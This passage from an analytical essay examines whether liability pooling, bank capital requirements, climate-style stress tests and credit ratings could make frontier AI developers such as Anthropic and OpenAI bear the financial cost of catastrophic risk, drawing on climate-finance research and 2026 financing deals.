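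The dangerous developer still stands to lose only $15 billion a year. The additional $30 billion falls on its rivals, which don't control its models, and Friedman hopes this would lead them to watch it closely and press it to be careful. They might agree on common safety tests and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, which a company would have less reason to do if it faced only its own losses. Large American law firms already insure one another through mutuals, even though they compete fiercely. But AI developers guard their methods from each other, and most would be very reluctant to give a rival's engineers access. They might also worry that safety agreements would break competition law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

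A developer might take more risks if its rivals had to help pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main solution is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has nothing left. He acknowledges that this could bankrupt a developer that is close to an important safety discovery, or lead it to sell its technology to someone less scrupulous. His alternatives include setting a fixed dollar threshold and treating the rivals' payments as loans.

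The plan also depends on courts finding a developer liable. If they rarely do, that developer's rivals have little to fear. Friedman would divide the bill by riskiness, which he suggests estimating from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to count, but they measure a developer's size, so two developers with the same figures would owe the same share even if one tested each new model for a year and the other for a week.

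## Bank capital rules and stress tests

The argument's fourth premise is that if an insurer or an official managed to put a fair price on the risk of an AI catastrophe, financial regulation could make developers pay it. Banks' capital requirements are compulsory, and supervisors already set them for every kind of loan, so they look like the most direct way to do this. But they affect a developer mainly through the interest on its bank loans, and the largest developers get most of their money elsewhere.

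### How a risk weight reaches a borrower

The earlier example of a $1 billion loan to a developer used the 8 percent minimum, but supervisors generally expect banks to hold somewhat more. At a 10 percent requirement, raising the risk weight from 100 to 150 percent increases the owners' share from $100 million to $150 million. If owners' money again costs ten percentage points more than debt, the extra $50 million costs the bank $5 million a year, or 0.5 percent of the loan.

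The developer may not pay all of that, because a bank with strong competitors might accept a lower profit instead. A bank with more capital is also less likely to fail, so its owners may settle for a lower return, which would shrink the ten-point gap. But a bank that is short of capital may refuse the loan, which could hurt the developer more than an extra half point of interest would.

### When a surcharge fails to cut pollution

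Oehmke and Opp (2025), in *Green Capital Requirements*, built a mathematical model to find out whether higher capital requirements on loans to polluters would reduce carbon emissions. The banks in it have a limited amount of their owners' money and lend first to the borrowers who can offer the highest return on it. The most that a borrower can offer is

(project's profit + deposit insurance subsidy) ÷ (size of loan × capital requirement)

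Deposit insurance subsidizes these banks because it covers losses larger than the owners' stake and the banks pay nothing for it. A higher capital requirement makes a loan less attractive to the owners because they bear more of the losses and must tie up more of their own money.

Ignoring the subsidy, suppose that oil companies and wind farms each want to borrow $100. The oil projects would earn a profit of $4 and the wind projects $2. If banks must hold capital equal to 10 percent of their loans, each set of loans requires $10 of capital, so oil can offer banks a return of 40 percent on that capital and wind 20 percent. If the banks have only $15 of capital, they lend the oil companies the full $100 and have $5 left, which supports $50 of loans to wind farms.

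Now the supervisor raises the capital requirement for oil loans to 12 percent. Oil companies can still offer the banks a 33 percent return on capital, so the banks still lend them $100, but those loans now require $12 of capital. The remaining $3 supports only $30 of wind loans. The surcharge has cut lending to wind farms by $20 without reducing lending to oil companies. A requirement of 25 percent would work much better, because oil companies could then offer only a 16 percent return. The banks would fund the wind farms in full and use their last $5 of capital to lend the oil companies $20.

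Oehmke and Opp also simulated banks that could raise new capital and lend to 10,000 clean and 10,000 dirty firms of varying profitability. When they increased the capital requirement for loans to dirty firms from 15 to 20 percent, 1,253 firms lost their loans, and about a third of those were clean.

If banks have plenty of capital, even an extreme capital requirement may not stop them from funding oil. With $110 of capital, the banks in the example could meet a 10 percent requirement on the wind farm loans, fund the oil loans entirely with their owners' money, and still earn 4 percent on the oil. A tax of more than $4 would stop the oil projects no matter who financed them. Capital rules also fail to reduce emissions if the oil companies can sell bonds to investors instead of borrowing from banks. Oehmke and Opp point out that a supervisor who cared only about banks would welcome that switch,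 because it takes risk out of the banking system.

There is little real-world evidence on this kind of rule. The EU lowered capital requirements for loans to small businesses in 2014, and Oehmke and Opp describe the evidence on the change's effects as mixed.

They do find one promising use for a surcharge, which is to help a government introduce a carbon tax. Suppose banks have lent heavily to oil companies. A carbon tax would bankrupt some of those companies, and taxpayers might then have to rescue the banks' depositors, so the government puts off the tax. Banks expect this delay and keep lending to oil companies, which makes the tax still harder to introduce. If the supervisor makes banks fund their oil loans with much more of their owners' money, the owners can absorb the losses and the government can introduce the tax.

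### What climate supervision changed

Climate supervision can affect what banks write down, whom they lend to, and how much their borrowers emit. Only lower emissions help the climate, and most of the evidence is about the first two.

The Bank of England's 2021 climate exercise asked seven large banks and building societies, along with a group of insurers, to estimate their losses over 30 years. In its late-action scenario, the carbon price stays at $30 a tonne until 2030, then climbs to more than $1,000 by 2050. Britain has a short recession, and unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. According to the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), the banks projected about £110 billion of extra losses, an average of less than £4 billion a year, with around 40 percent of the total coming in the first five years of the transition. The Bank thought firms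 could bear the cost of moving to net zero without much damage to their capital.

The estimates were very rough. When different firms assessed the same corporate customers, the most cautious predicted losses about ten times as high on average as the least cautious. Banks often didn't know where their customers' buildings were or how much carbon their suppliers emitted. The banks said they planned to lend less to oil, gas and mining companies and more to renewable energy, but these plans weren't binding.

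The Bank of England also said it would not use the results to set capital requirements. It called capital "not an appropriate tool" for dealing with the causes of climate change, because direct climate policy would probably work better and a capital rule designed to cut emissions could make banks less safe. It left open whether banks needed more capital to protect themselves from climate losses. In a follow-up report, the Bank of England (2023) said existing rules captured these risks at least partly. The law firm Linklaters noted that the Bank still did not require extra capital against carbon-intensive assets. This was consistent with Carney's position eight years earlier, when he rejected using capital rules to speed up the move away from carbon.

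The ECB put more pressure on banks to improve their risk management. Alvarez & Marsal's *ECB Climate Stress Test 2022* (2022), a consultancy's summary, reports that of 104 banks, one scored green, 36 yellow, 53 amber and 14 red. The ECB gave banks until the end of 2024 to meet all its climate expectations, and it later penalised Abanca for a late risk assessment. These measures clearly produced more assessments, but researchers using loan data have reached different conclusions about whether they changed lending.

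*Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied a French pilot climate stress test that ran from July 2020 to April 2021. Nine banking groups took part, holding 85 percent of the French banking system's assets. No bank could fail the test, and it had no effect on capital requirements. The study used 1,673 syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one large borrower, to French companies between 2015 and 2023. It compared the change in lending to high emitters with the change in lending to low emitters, and checked whether the difference was larger at the nine groups than at other banks.

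Participating banks lent high emitters an estimated 38 percent more than they otherwise would have, and charged them about 0.16 percentage points more interest. That rate increase is about a third of the half-point surcharge in the example above, and it happened without any change in capital rules. The borrowers became more likely to adopt emission policies and targets, and used a larger share of renewable energy. But their total emissions did not fall, and they did not drop environmentally harmful suppliers.

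Fuchs and colleagues think banks learned enough about their borrowers from the exercise to support them through a long transition. A less flattering explanation is that banks found they could charge polluters a little more and were happy to do more business with them. Emissions may also fall only after the period studied, since new machinery takes years to plan and install. The exercise would still have looked like a success if judged only by targets and policies.

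By contrast, *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* (Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, 2025) found that banks in the ECB's exercise cut credit to high-emitting industries compared with banks that did not take part, although the test had no consequences for capital. The cuts affected smaller borrowers more. Only the banks that did best in the test made significant cuts, which suggests that the exercise had the least effect on the banks that most needed to improve.

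de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026), in *Stress Testing European Banks’ Transition Risk and Lending Behavior*, used more than two million observations of new loans and found no significant average change in how much extra banks charged carbon-intensive borrowers. Behind that average, banks had shifted new lending away from their more carbon-intensive existing customers. They charged new customers about 0.1 percentage points more for each standard deviation of carbon intensity, which is a typical gap between borrowers. Customers who stayed with their bank saw little change in price. de Bandt and colleagues had to estimate companies' emissions, so these figures are less exact than the number of loans suggests.

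The disagreement with the French study may come partly from the type of loan, because syndicated loans go to large companies with many lenders to choose from. In any case, both studies of the ECB test are about lending, and a company that loses a loan from one bank may keep polluting with money from another.

Regulators in Brazil came closer to using capital itself. From 2017, banks with assets above 10 percent of the country's GDP had to include environmental risks when they assessed how much capital they needed. Miguel, Pedraza and Ruiz-Ortega (2024) studied the results in *Climate-change regulations* and also describe them in the World Bank's *Climate Change Regulations*. The large banks moved lending away from 332 environmentally exposed industries and gave those industries shorter loans. Smaller banks, which were exempt, lent them more and for longer, which fully offset the reduction.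 Economists call it substitution when another lender or investor replaces one that withdraws.

The researchers then compared places where the large banks had the strongest presence with places where their presence was weaker. They found no difference in the exposed companies' total employment or greenhouse gas emissions. Some of the smallest companies did suffer, because they struggled to switch banks. The environmental risk had also moved to smaller banks that the rule didn't cover, which is a problem for a measure meant to protect the banking system.

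*Banking on Deforestation* (2024), a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that after the authorities became less able to enforce environmental law in the Brazilian Amazon, banks greatly increased lending to farm businesses that cleared forest. A bank has much less reason to avoid such a business if the state is unlikely to punish the business. Banks may therefore strengthen the effect of a safety law that governments enforce, but they are a poor replacement for one.

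| Measure | Banks' assessments | Lending | Borrowers' emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England exercise, 2021 | New loss estimates and known gaps in data | Plans only | Outside the exercise |
| French pilot, 2020–21 (Fuchs and colleagues) | More discussion of climate risk | More to high emitters, at a higher price | No improvement |
| ECB test, 2022 (Gschossmann and colleagues) | Scores for each bank | Less to high-emitting industries | Outside the study |
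| ECB test, 2021–22 (de Bandt and colleagues) | As above | Average pricing unchanged; some lending shifted | Outside the study |
| Brazilian rule, 2017 (Miguel and colleagues) | Environmental risk added to capital assessments | Less from large banks, more from small ones | No difference |

None of these studies tested a large capital surcharge on loans to polluters, because none of the supervisors imposed one. The strongest version of capital rules is therefore untried. Borrowers could still respond to it by raising money elsewhere, and AI developers have more alternatives to banks than most Brazilian companies do.

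### Who finances frontier developers

Shareholders have provided most of Anthropic's money, and bank capital rules don't affect what a pension fund or a private investor pays for a share. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its debt was $6.2 billion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the November share sale raised $81 billion, almost all from new shares sold by the company.

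Cloud and chip companies both invest in AI developers and supply them. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. A long contract with such a supplier can serve much the same purpose as a loan. If a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre and a developer promises to rent it for ten years, the developer can use it without borrowing. The developer owes the rent to the cloud company, so no bank has to hold capital against that promise. Google can also pay for its own models from its other businesses' profits.

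Developers and their suppliers can raise more money by selling bonds, mostly to insurers and investment funds. They can also borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. Bank supervisors don't set capital requirements for the loans these funds make, but they have some influence over the funds because the funds often borrow from banks. Banks provide credit lines, lend to the companies that build data centres, and earn fees for arranging share and bond sales.

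Oehmke and Opp's model works best when borrowers depend on banks and banks are short of capital. A frontier developer with $131 billion in cash and a choice of investors is nearly the opposite case.

### The surcharge on Anthropic's debt

If all of Anthropic's $6.2 billion of debt came from banks and supervisors added half a percentage point to its cost, Anthropic would pay an extra $31 million a year. Ortutay reports that the company has committed to spend $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the next 12 months. The extra interest would be about 0.04 percent of that.

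A much harsher rule would make little difference. The most a supervisor could sensibly do is make banks fund the loans entirely with their owners' money, raising the owners' share of each loan from 10 to 100 percent. With a 10 percent capital requirement, that means a risk weight of 1,000 percent. If owners' money costs ten percentage points more than borrowed money, the extra 90 percent would add nine points to the cost of the loans, or $558 million a year. This is still only 0.8 percent of the year's computing commitments, and Anthropic could avoid it by repaying the loans out of its cash.

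The surcharge could matter more if developers borrow more. Ortutay puts Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming years at $900 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at about $800 billion. Both figures far exceed the company's cash. If it borrowed $200 billion from banks, a surcharge of half a percentage point would cost it $1 billion a year. A board would notice that, but the cost would be unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing an important model a few months early.

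Because every developer would pay this surcharge equally, it would also give Anthropic no reason to be more careful. If a supervisor removed the surcharge for developers that passed an outside safety test, Anthropic would gain at most $31 million a year by passing, which might cover some of the testing but hardly a delay.

### Lending for data centres

Data centres are a far larger target than Anthropic's debt. Bloomberg Law's *AI ‘Contagion Channels’ Show Huge Economic Risk If Bubble Bursts* (2026) reported in January that large technology companies were on course to invest $500 billion in them during the year. Not all of that comes from banks, since these companies also have large profits to spend.

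Suppose a property company builds a $10 billion data centre with $7 billion of bank loans and rents it to a developer for $1.5 billion a year. A half-point surcharge on the loans costs the property company $35 million a year. If it passes all of that on, the developer's rent rises by a little over 2 percent. That would slightly discourage building and so might slow AI development a little, but it would also raise the cost of data centres that store hospital records or stream films.

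A supervisor could try to reward careful tenants by tying the risk weight on data centre loans to the terms of the lease. The weight might stay at 100 percent if the lease required the tenant to pass outside safety tests, and rise to 150 percent otherwise. For this one building, accepting the tests could then be worth up to $35 million a year to the tenant. Banks already check whether borrowers' buildings are insured, so checking for a safety certificate wouldn't be hard, but somebody else would have to decide what the certificate meant. An AI developer that disliked the tests could also look for a landlord who had borrowed from a private credit fund instead of a bank.

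Oehmke and Opp's argument about carbon taxes suggests a better reason to raise capital requirements here. Suppose banks have lent $500 billion for data centres, and a government is considering whether to halt the training of the most powerful models after a serious accident. A halt would cause rents to collapse, and the banks would lose 30 percent of those loans, or $150 billion. With a capital requirement of 10 percent and a risk weight of 100 percent, they would have only $50 billion of capital behind the loans. The other $100 billion would come out of the capital behind their other loans, and some banks might fail. A government that feared a banking crisis might let the training continue.

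With a risk weight of 300 percent, the banks would have $150 billion of capital behind the loans. The banks' owners would still lose a lot of money, but depositors would be safe and the government would be freer to act. Oehmke and Opp write in the journal version of their paper that the model applies wherever a regulator considers both credit risk and the allocation of credit, and this seems a natural case. The rule would only need to be in place before the government had to decide, and it could work without identifying the safer developers or making loans expensive enough to change any developer's plans.

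This approach has two problems. In the model, a supervisor who thinks only about banks would not set such high requirements, because the loans look profitable as long as the government does nothing. A legislature might have to tell supervisors to prepare for strict AI laws that it had not yet passed. Bank capital also doesn't protect shareholders in AI companies. A halt to training could destroy much of the value of a company like Anthropic, and many people with AI shares in their pensions would object even if every bank was safe.

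### What an AI stress test would need

A stress test avoids one of the problems with pricing, because a supervisor can ask what banks would lose in a catastrophe without knowing how likely the catastrophe is. But the supervisor must describe the event in enough detail for a bank to calculate its losses.

Such a scenario might begin with thieves stealing a frontier model and using it to shut down hospitals and power companies in several countries for three weeks. Thousands of people die. Courts hold the developer liable, insurers refuse many of the claims, and governments halt the training of the most capable models for two years. The economy goes into recession.

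A bank with $200 billion of loans and $20 billion of capital could then estimate its losses on each type of loan. Suppose it loses 40 percent of the $10 billion it has lent to data-centre builders, or $4 billion, and 20 percent of the $5 billion it has lent to private credit funds, or $1 billion. It also loses 2 percent of its remaining $185 billion of ordinary loans in the recession, or $3.7 billion. Its capital falls from $20 billion to $11.3 billion. If the supervisor's minimum is $12 billion, the bank has to raise more capital.

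The arithmetic is easy, but all the percentages are invented. The Bank of England based its climate exercise on scenarios that central banks had developed together, and the path of the carbon price summarised government policy in a single number that banks could apply to each customer. Even so, the banks' estimates for the same customers differed tenfold. An AI scenario would have no equivalent of the carbon price. The supervisor would have to choose the length of the outage, the size of the court awards and the length of the halt, and changing any of these could completely change the result. The supervisor would probably also want a horizon of two or three years, since a 30-year path for AI would be guesswork.

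To give developers a reason to be careful, the scenario would also have to treat careful developers better than careless ones. Otherwise, as in the earlier bankruptcy example, a bank could improve its result simply by lending less. The British exercise put particular emphasis on whether banks could evaluate individual companies' plans for reaching net zero. An AI version could ask banks to judge how well each developer protects its models from theft, and assume smaller losses on loans to those that do it well. Very few banks have staff who could judge this, though they could rely on outside testers.

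No financial authority appears to have run or announced a stress test of this kind. The closest official exercises deal with cyberattacks. They include the ECB's test of 109 banks and the scenarios that the Bank of England and the ESRB described in 2026. These exercises cover how banks would cope with an attack, but not the losses that lenders would face from an AI developer's liability or a long halt in its training. Moody's has outlined a scenario in which the value of AI-related companies falls by 40 percent, as Bloomberg Law reported. But Moody's is not a public authority, and its scenario is a market crash rather than a catastrophe.

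An official exercise might still be worth running for what the supervisor would learn. The French climate pilot showed that banks often didn't know where their borrowers' factories were, and an AI exercise would probably show that banks don't know which of their borrowers depend on the same model.

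## Credit ratings

Bank capital rules affect only what banks lend. A credit rating applies to a company's debt whoever holds it, so it also influences the bond funds, insurers and private credit funds that bank supervisors mostly can't reach. If rating agencies gave careless AI developers lower ratings, a developer couldn't escape the effect by changing lenders. Ratings are therefore a more promising way than bank capital rules to pass the price of catastrophic risk on to developers, provided the agencies take that risk into account.

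### How an agency reaches a rating

S&P's analysts first assess the strength of a company's business and finances. To assess the finances, they often compare debt with EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). A company with $30 billion of debt and $10 billion of EBITDA has a ratio of 3. The analysts then choose a provisional grade, adjust it for factors such as cash reserves, the quality of management or a rich parent company that would help in a crisis, and put it to a committee vote.

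Credit grades from AAA down to BBB are investment grade, and those from BB down are speculative, or "junk" (Koharki, 2026, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*). Pluses and minuses divide the grades further, so the boundary is between BBB- and BB+. Moody's writes Baa1, Baa2 and Baa3 where S&P and Fitch write BBB+, BBB and BBB-.

The grades correspond loosely to how often companies default. In S&P's long-run records, roughly 1.5 percent of BBB companies defaulted within five years, compared with about 6 percent of BB companies.

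In the earlier example, a developer had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Over five years, that comes to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent, which is more than three times the usual BBB default rate, even before counting ordinary business risks. An agency that believed the 1 percent figure would have to rate the developer as junk. A 0.1 percent annual chance would add only about half a percentage point to the five-year default risk, and the developer might well be investment grade. If the agency could tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent, its rating could be quite sensitive to how likely a catastrophe is but, like the interest rate on a loan, not to how large it would be.

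### Why the investment-grade line matters

Many pension funds and insurers limit how much junk debt they hold, because of regulation or their own investment rules. The latest international bank rules also use the line between junk and investment grade in countries that allow outside ratings. A BBB- corporate loan gets a risk weight of 75 percent and a BB+ loan gets 100 percent, so a bank needs a third more capital for a loan just below the line. After the 2008 crisis, Congress told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but American insurance regulators still rely on them.

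Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) puts the investment-grade corporate bond market at $8.6 trillion. A company loses many of the buyers in that market when its rating slips from BBB- to BB+, but very few when it slips from A to A-.

### A good borrower can be a dangerous company

A credit rating is an opinion on whether lenders will get their money back. Philip Morris International sells a product that kills many of its customers, but it has a solid rating because it reliably pays its debts. An environmental or safety score, by contrast, is an opinion on how a company behaves. An AI developer that tests each model for a year but is nearly out of cash would get a better safety score and a worse credit rating than one that tests for a week and has $100 billion in the bank.

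The two opinions coincide when bad conduct is likely to cost the company a lot of money within a few years. In May 2019 Moody's changed its outlook on Equifax, an American credit bureau, to negative because of the costs of a 2017 data breach that had exposed the records of nearly 150 million people. An agency could treat the theft of a frontier model the same way. However, Moody's acted almost two years after the breach, when Equifax was already facing the costs.

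### What the agencies did about climate change

Researchers at the European Central Bank have studied how far ratings reflect climate risk, partly because the ECB relies on ratings when deciding which bonds to accept as security for loans to banks. *Disclosure of climate change risk in credit ratings* (Breitenstein, Ciummo and Walch, 2022) found that the agencies described climate risk in different ways and disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how much it had affected their ratings.

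Carbone and colleagues (2021), in *The low-carbon transition, climate commitments and firm credit risk*, found that after governments signed the Paris Agreement in 2015, the credit ratings of the companies most exposed to a move away from carbon worsened relative to those of similar companies. The effect was larger in Europe than in the United States, probably because people expected stricter climate policy there. As in the Brazilian evidence on lending to farms that cleared forest, financial firms responded when they expected the state to act.

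Companies that disclosed their emissions and promised to cut them also tended to have lower credit risk. This may be because well-run companies are more likely to make such disclosures and promises and less likely to default. Promises are also easy to make, and in the French climate pilot, borrowers adopted more targets without reducing their total emissions.

In 2021 S&P began publishing scores from 1 to 5 for how much environmental, social and governance matters had affected a company's rating. It stopped in August 2023, saying that written explanations were more useful. S&P still considered these matters in its ratings, but anyone comparing thousands of companies now had to read the written explanation for each one.

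The best evidence that the tool works would be a climate-related downgrade that made a company pollute less. In early 2021, S&P judged that oil and gas had become a riskier industry, partly because of the energy transition, and that February it cut ExxonMobil and Chevron from AA to AA-. Both ratings remained far above junk. In October 2023, ExxonMobil agreed to buy another large oil producer for about $60 billion, and Chevron agreed to buy one for about $53 billion. They might have expanded more at AA, but no study appears to have found that a climate-related downgrade reduced a company's emissions.

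Ratings had more influence in California, though indirectly. In November 2018 a power line owned by the utility PG&E started a fire that killed 85 people. S&P and Moody's cut the company's rating to junk in January 2019, and it filed for bankruptcy later that month, facing an estimated $30 billion of fire liabilities. The agencies then warned that California's other large utilities could also lose their investment-grade ratings unless the state changed its liability rules. Those warnings helped frighten the legislature into acting. In July it created a wildfire fund and offered better terms to utilities that earned a yearly safety certificate, so the reward for safety came from the new law rather than from the ratings.

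### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Oracle rents computing power to AI developers and has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. On 9 July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk. PPC Land (2026) explains that Oracle planned to invest up to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year, far above the $60 billion S&P had expected, and would spend nearly $42 billion more cash than it took in. S&P also counted $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

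OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion that customers had contracted to pay Oracle. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might be stuck with the leases or have to find new tenants at lower rents. S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk", according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. A year earlier, Moody's had raised a similar worry about Oracle's reliance on a few AI companies, according to Cyprus Mail (2025).

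S&P reasons that OpenAI's ability to pay depends on continued enthusiasm for AI and on its models staying ahead of the market. This could make lenders dislike caution. If OpenAI held back a model for six months of testing and a rival took its customers, OpenAI would look like a riskier tenant and Oracle like a riskier borrower. A serious accident could also make OpenAI lose its lead, but PPC Land mentions neither accidents nor lawsuits in its account of S&P's reasons.

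The rating affected how Oracle raised money. Ranganathan reports in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* that S&P could cut the rating again if debt stayed above 4.5 times EBITDA, and that the interest on a $10 billion credit line depends on Oracle's rating. Oracle planned to sell $20 billion of shares, and analysts expected it to spend less on share buybacks. These steps are expensive, and S&P took the share sale as evidence that Oracle meant to remain investment grade. But Oracle still planned to invest as much as $95 billion, so it changed how it paid for the data centres more than how many it built.

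Moody's and Fitch left their ratings of Oracle unchanged on 2 November, but traders were much more pessimistic. *Credit Markets Brand Oracle and SpaceX as Junk* (Scott, 2026) reports that on 25 November insurance against an Oracle default cost 3.77 percent a year, or $377,000 to protect $10 million of debt. If lenders would recover 40 percent after a default, this price implies a default risk of about 6 percent a year (3.77 ÷ 0.6). Part of the price is extra profit for the seller, so this estimate is probably too high. S&P defends its rating by arguing that Oracle deserves time to prove that its AI contracts will produce cash. Koharki, an accounting professor, thinks the forecasts behind that argument don't make sense.

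### SpaceX's early rating

SpaceX develops AI models as well as rockets, so its rating is a more direct test. All three big agencies rated it investment grade within a week of its stock market debut in June 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Moody's gave it Baa1, the grade Nvidia first received after 16 years as a public company with steady free cash flow (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

Investors considered SpaceX's debt riskier than its credit ratings implied. Treasury & Risk (2026) reports that the company's ten-year bonds paid 1.4 percentage points more than US government bonds and about 0.4 points more than debt with similar ratings. The bonds' price soon fell, partly because SpaceX's shares had lost more than $600 billion in value. By late November, insurance against a SpaceX default cost 2.96 percent of the insured amount per year, a level normally associated with junk-rated debt.

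Fitch called the company's dependence on Elon Musk a "key rating constraint", and Asianet Newsable also lists delays to the Starship rocket and to new satellites among the agencies' concerns. These concerns show that agencies can consider conduct and governance when they think either could lead to missed payments, but none of the concerns is about a dangerous AI model.

### The campaign to rate Anthropic and OpenAI

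Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that banks advising the two companies pressed rating agencies during 2026 to give both investment-grade ratings once they listed their shares. By the time this became public in September, OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. Anthropic listed in November, but none of the three big agencies had published a rating for it by 23 November. Managers of large bond funds expected a grade in the BB range. The investment firm Blackstone, which finances Anthropic's chips, had expected investment grade but told investors in October that a junk rating was possible.

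A smaller agency, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), had already rated Anthropic BB+ in June. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied its revenue, its adjusted operating income and a forecast for the next quarter, but neither EBITDA nor free cash flow. KBRA estimated those itself and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. An agency that had to estimate how much cash a developer generates was poorly placed to judge its defences against model theft.

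| Company | Moody's | S&P | Fitch | Risks named in accounts of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Baa2 | BBB- | BBB | Debt, cash deficits, dependence on OpenAI |
| SpaceX (June) | Baa1 | BBB | BBB+ | Negative cash flow, dependence on Musk, rocket and satellite delays |
| Anthropic | None by 23 November | None by 23 November | None by 23 November | KBRA gave BB+ on limited financial data |

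S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) lists what S&P is watching across the largest AI infrastructure companies: whether AI earns money, whether demand lasts, whether there is too much capacity, and how to treat commitments that resemble debt. The list does not include safety failures or legal liability. These could still matter indirectly, because demand for data centres would fall quickly if a government halted training after an accident.

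### Guarantees that let lenders look past the developer

Anthropic has access to far more borrowed money than the $6.2 billion of debt listed in its share filing. In June, Apollo and Blackstone arranged a $35 billion deal in which a separate company borrows money, buys chips designed by Google and Broadcom, and leases them to Anthropic. 张 explains in *以担保换订单！* that if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the senior lenders are owed, Broadcom pays the difference.

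If Anthropic defaulted while owing the senior lenders $20 billion, and the chips sold for $12 billion, Broadcom's guarantee would cover the remaining $8 billion and the senior lenders would lose nothing. They therefore need to worry much more about Broadcom's finances than about Anthropic's safety. In the June deal, $24 billion of senior notes paid 5.75 percent, while about $4.5 billion of junior notes without the guarantee paid 8.5 percent. Some of that gap exists because junior lenders are repaid after senior lenders, but it is still a useful sign of what Anthropic might pay to borrow on its own credit. 许, in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, reports that KBRA's BB+ rating was for this junior debt.

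A second deal, worth $63 billion, followed in October. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* puts the senior part at about $43.5 billion, all of which Broadcom agreed to support. Broadcom had also agreed to support up to $29 billion in the June deal, so it could owe more than $70 billion in the worst case, though its exposure should shrink as Anthropic pays for the chips. Broadcom had $19.6 billion of cash in May. S&P considered the first guarantee slightly negative for Broadcom's credit, and Moody's warned that the danger would grow if Broadcom made several such deals quickly.

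The guarantee moves the risk of an AI catastrophe to Broadcom rather than removing it from finance. If Anthropic caused a disaster and governments halted the training of large models, Anthropic might stop paying just as the chips lost most of their value. Broadcom therefore has a better reason than any senior lender to ask how Anthropic protects and tests its models. But Broadcom also makes money from selling chips to Anthropic, and accounts of the deals mention no safety conditions. Google has similarly mixed interests, since it part-owns Anthropic, competes with it and has backed the leases on five of its data centre sites.

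Agencies can rate such deals largely on the guarantor's creditworthiness. According to a column in The Information, S&P rated the debt for a Meta data centre in Louisiana A+, one step below Meta's own rating, because Meta had promised to pay if it left early. This is sensible credit analysis, but it lets a dangerous developer with a rich partner borrow cheaply.

### What went wrong with mortgage ratings

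The usual objection to relying on rating agencies is their record before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments. In a $100 pool, junior investors might bear the first $20 of losses, so the senior investors with the other $80 would lose money only if losses passed $20. Losses that large are very unlikely if borrowers default for separate reasons, such as illness or divorce, but much more likely if house prices fall across the whole country. The agencies badly underestimated how many borrowers could default together, and gave AAA ratings to large numbers of senior claims. The official American inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

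The agencies also had a reason to be generous, because the bank selling the securities chose and paid the agency. If one agency would rate $80 of the pool AAA and another only $70, the bank could hire the first. An agency that was too strict lost fees. The investors who relied on its opinion usually paid nothing and had no say in which agency the bank hired.

The same conflict exists with AI. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* predicts great pressure on the agencies to find new measures that flatter companies with little cash flow. But S&P did downgrade Oracle, and the doubts about AI debt are more public than the weakness of mortgage loans was. The agencies may also not know enough. An S&P director told The Information's columnist that with OpenAI "we don't see anything that goes on inside of them".

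Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark drew on this history in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They want governments to set the safety results that AI companies must achieve and to license private regulators, whose services the companies would have to buy. The companies would choose and pay their regulator, as borrowers choose and pay rating agencies, but a government would check the regulators' results and could take away their licences. Before 2008, rating agencies had much of the power of private regulators because official rules relied on their grades, but no authority held them to a standard of accuracy.

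That safeguard works well when failures are common. If a private regulator approves 1,000 medical devices and 50 injure patients, the government will notice. A lax regulator of frontier models might go ten years without a failure and then miss the one that matters, much as the mortgage ratings looked excellent while house prices were rising. The government in Hadfield and Clark's proposal would have to test the models itself, or at least inspect how the private regulators test them, instead of waiting for disasters.

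### Using safety ratings in credit analysis

Some of the information that rating agencies would need to assess AI safety already exists. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an index that grades AI developers on their safety practices. Moody's set a precedent in cybersecurity in 2021, when it invested $250 million in BitSight, which scores companies' defences from the outside. An agency could use an AI safety score when it judges a developer's management, and raise or lower the developer's credit rating by one step.

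For a company near the investment-grade threshold, a one-step upgrade could be worth a lot. If moving from BB+ to BBB- cut the interest on $60 billion of debt by one percentage point, the developer would save $600 million a year. That is almost twenty times the $31 million that a half-point surcharge on Anthropic's $6.2 billion of debt would cost. Anthropic also has another incentive to reach investment grade, because its credit line may become less restrictive if at least two of the three big agencies give it that rating. One step would matter little to Google, which is rated far above the threshold.

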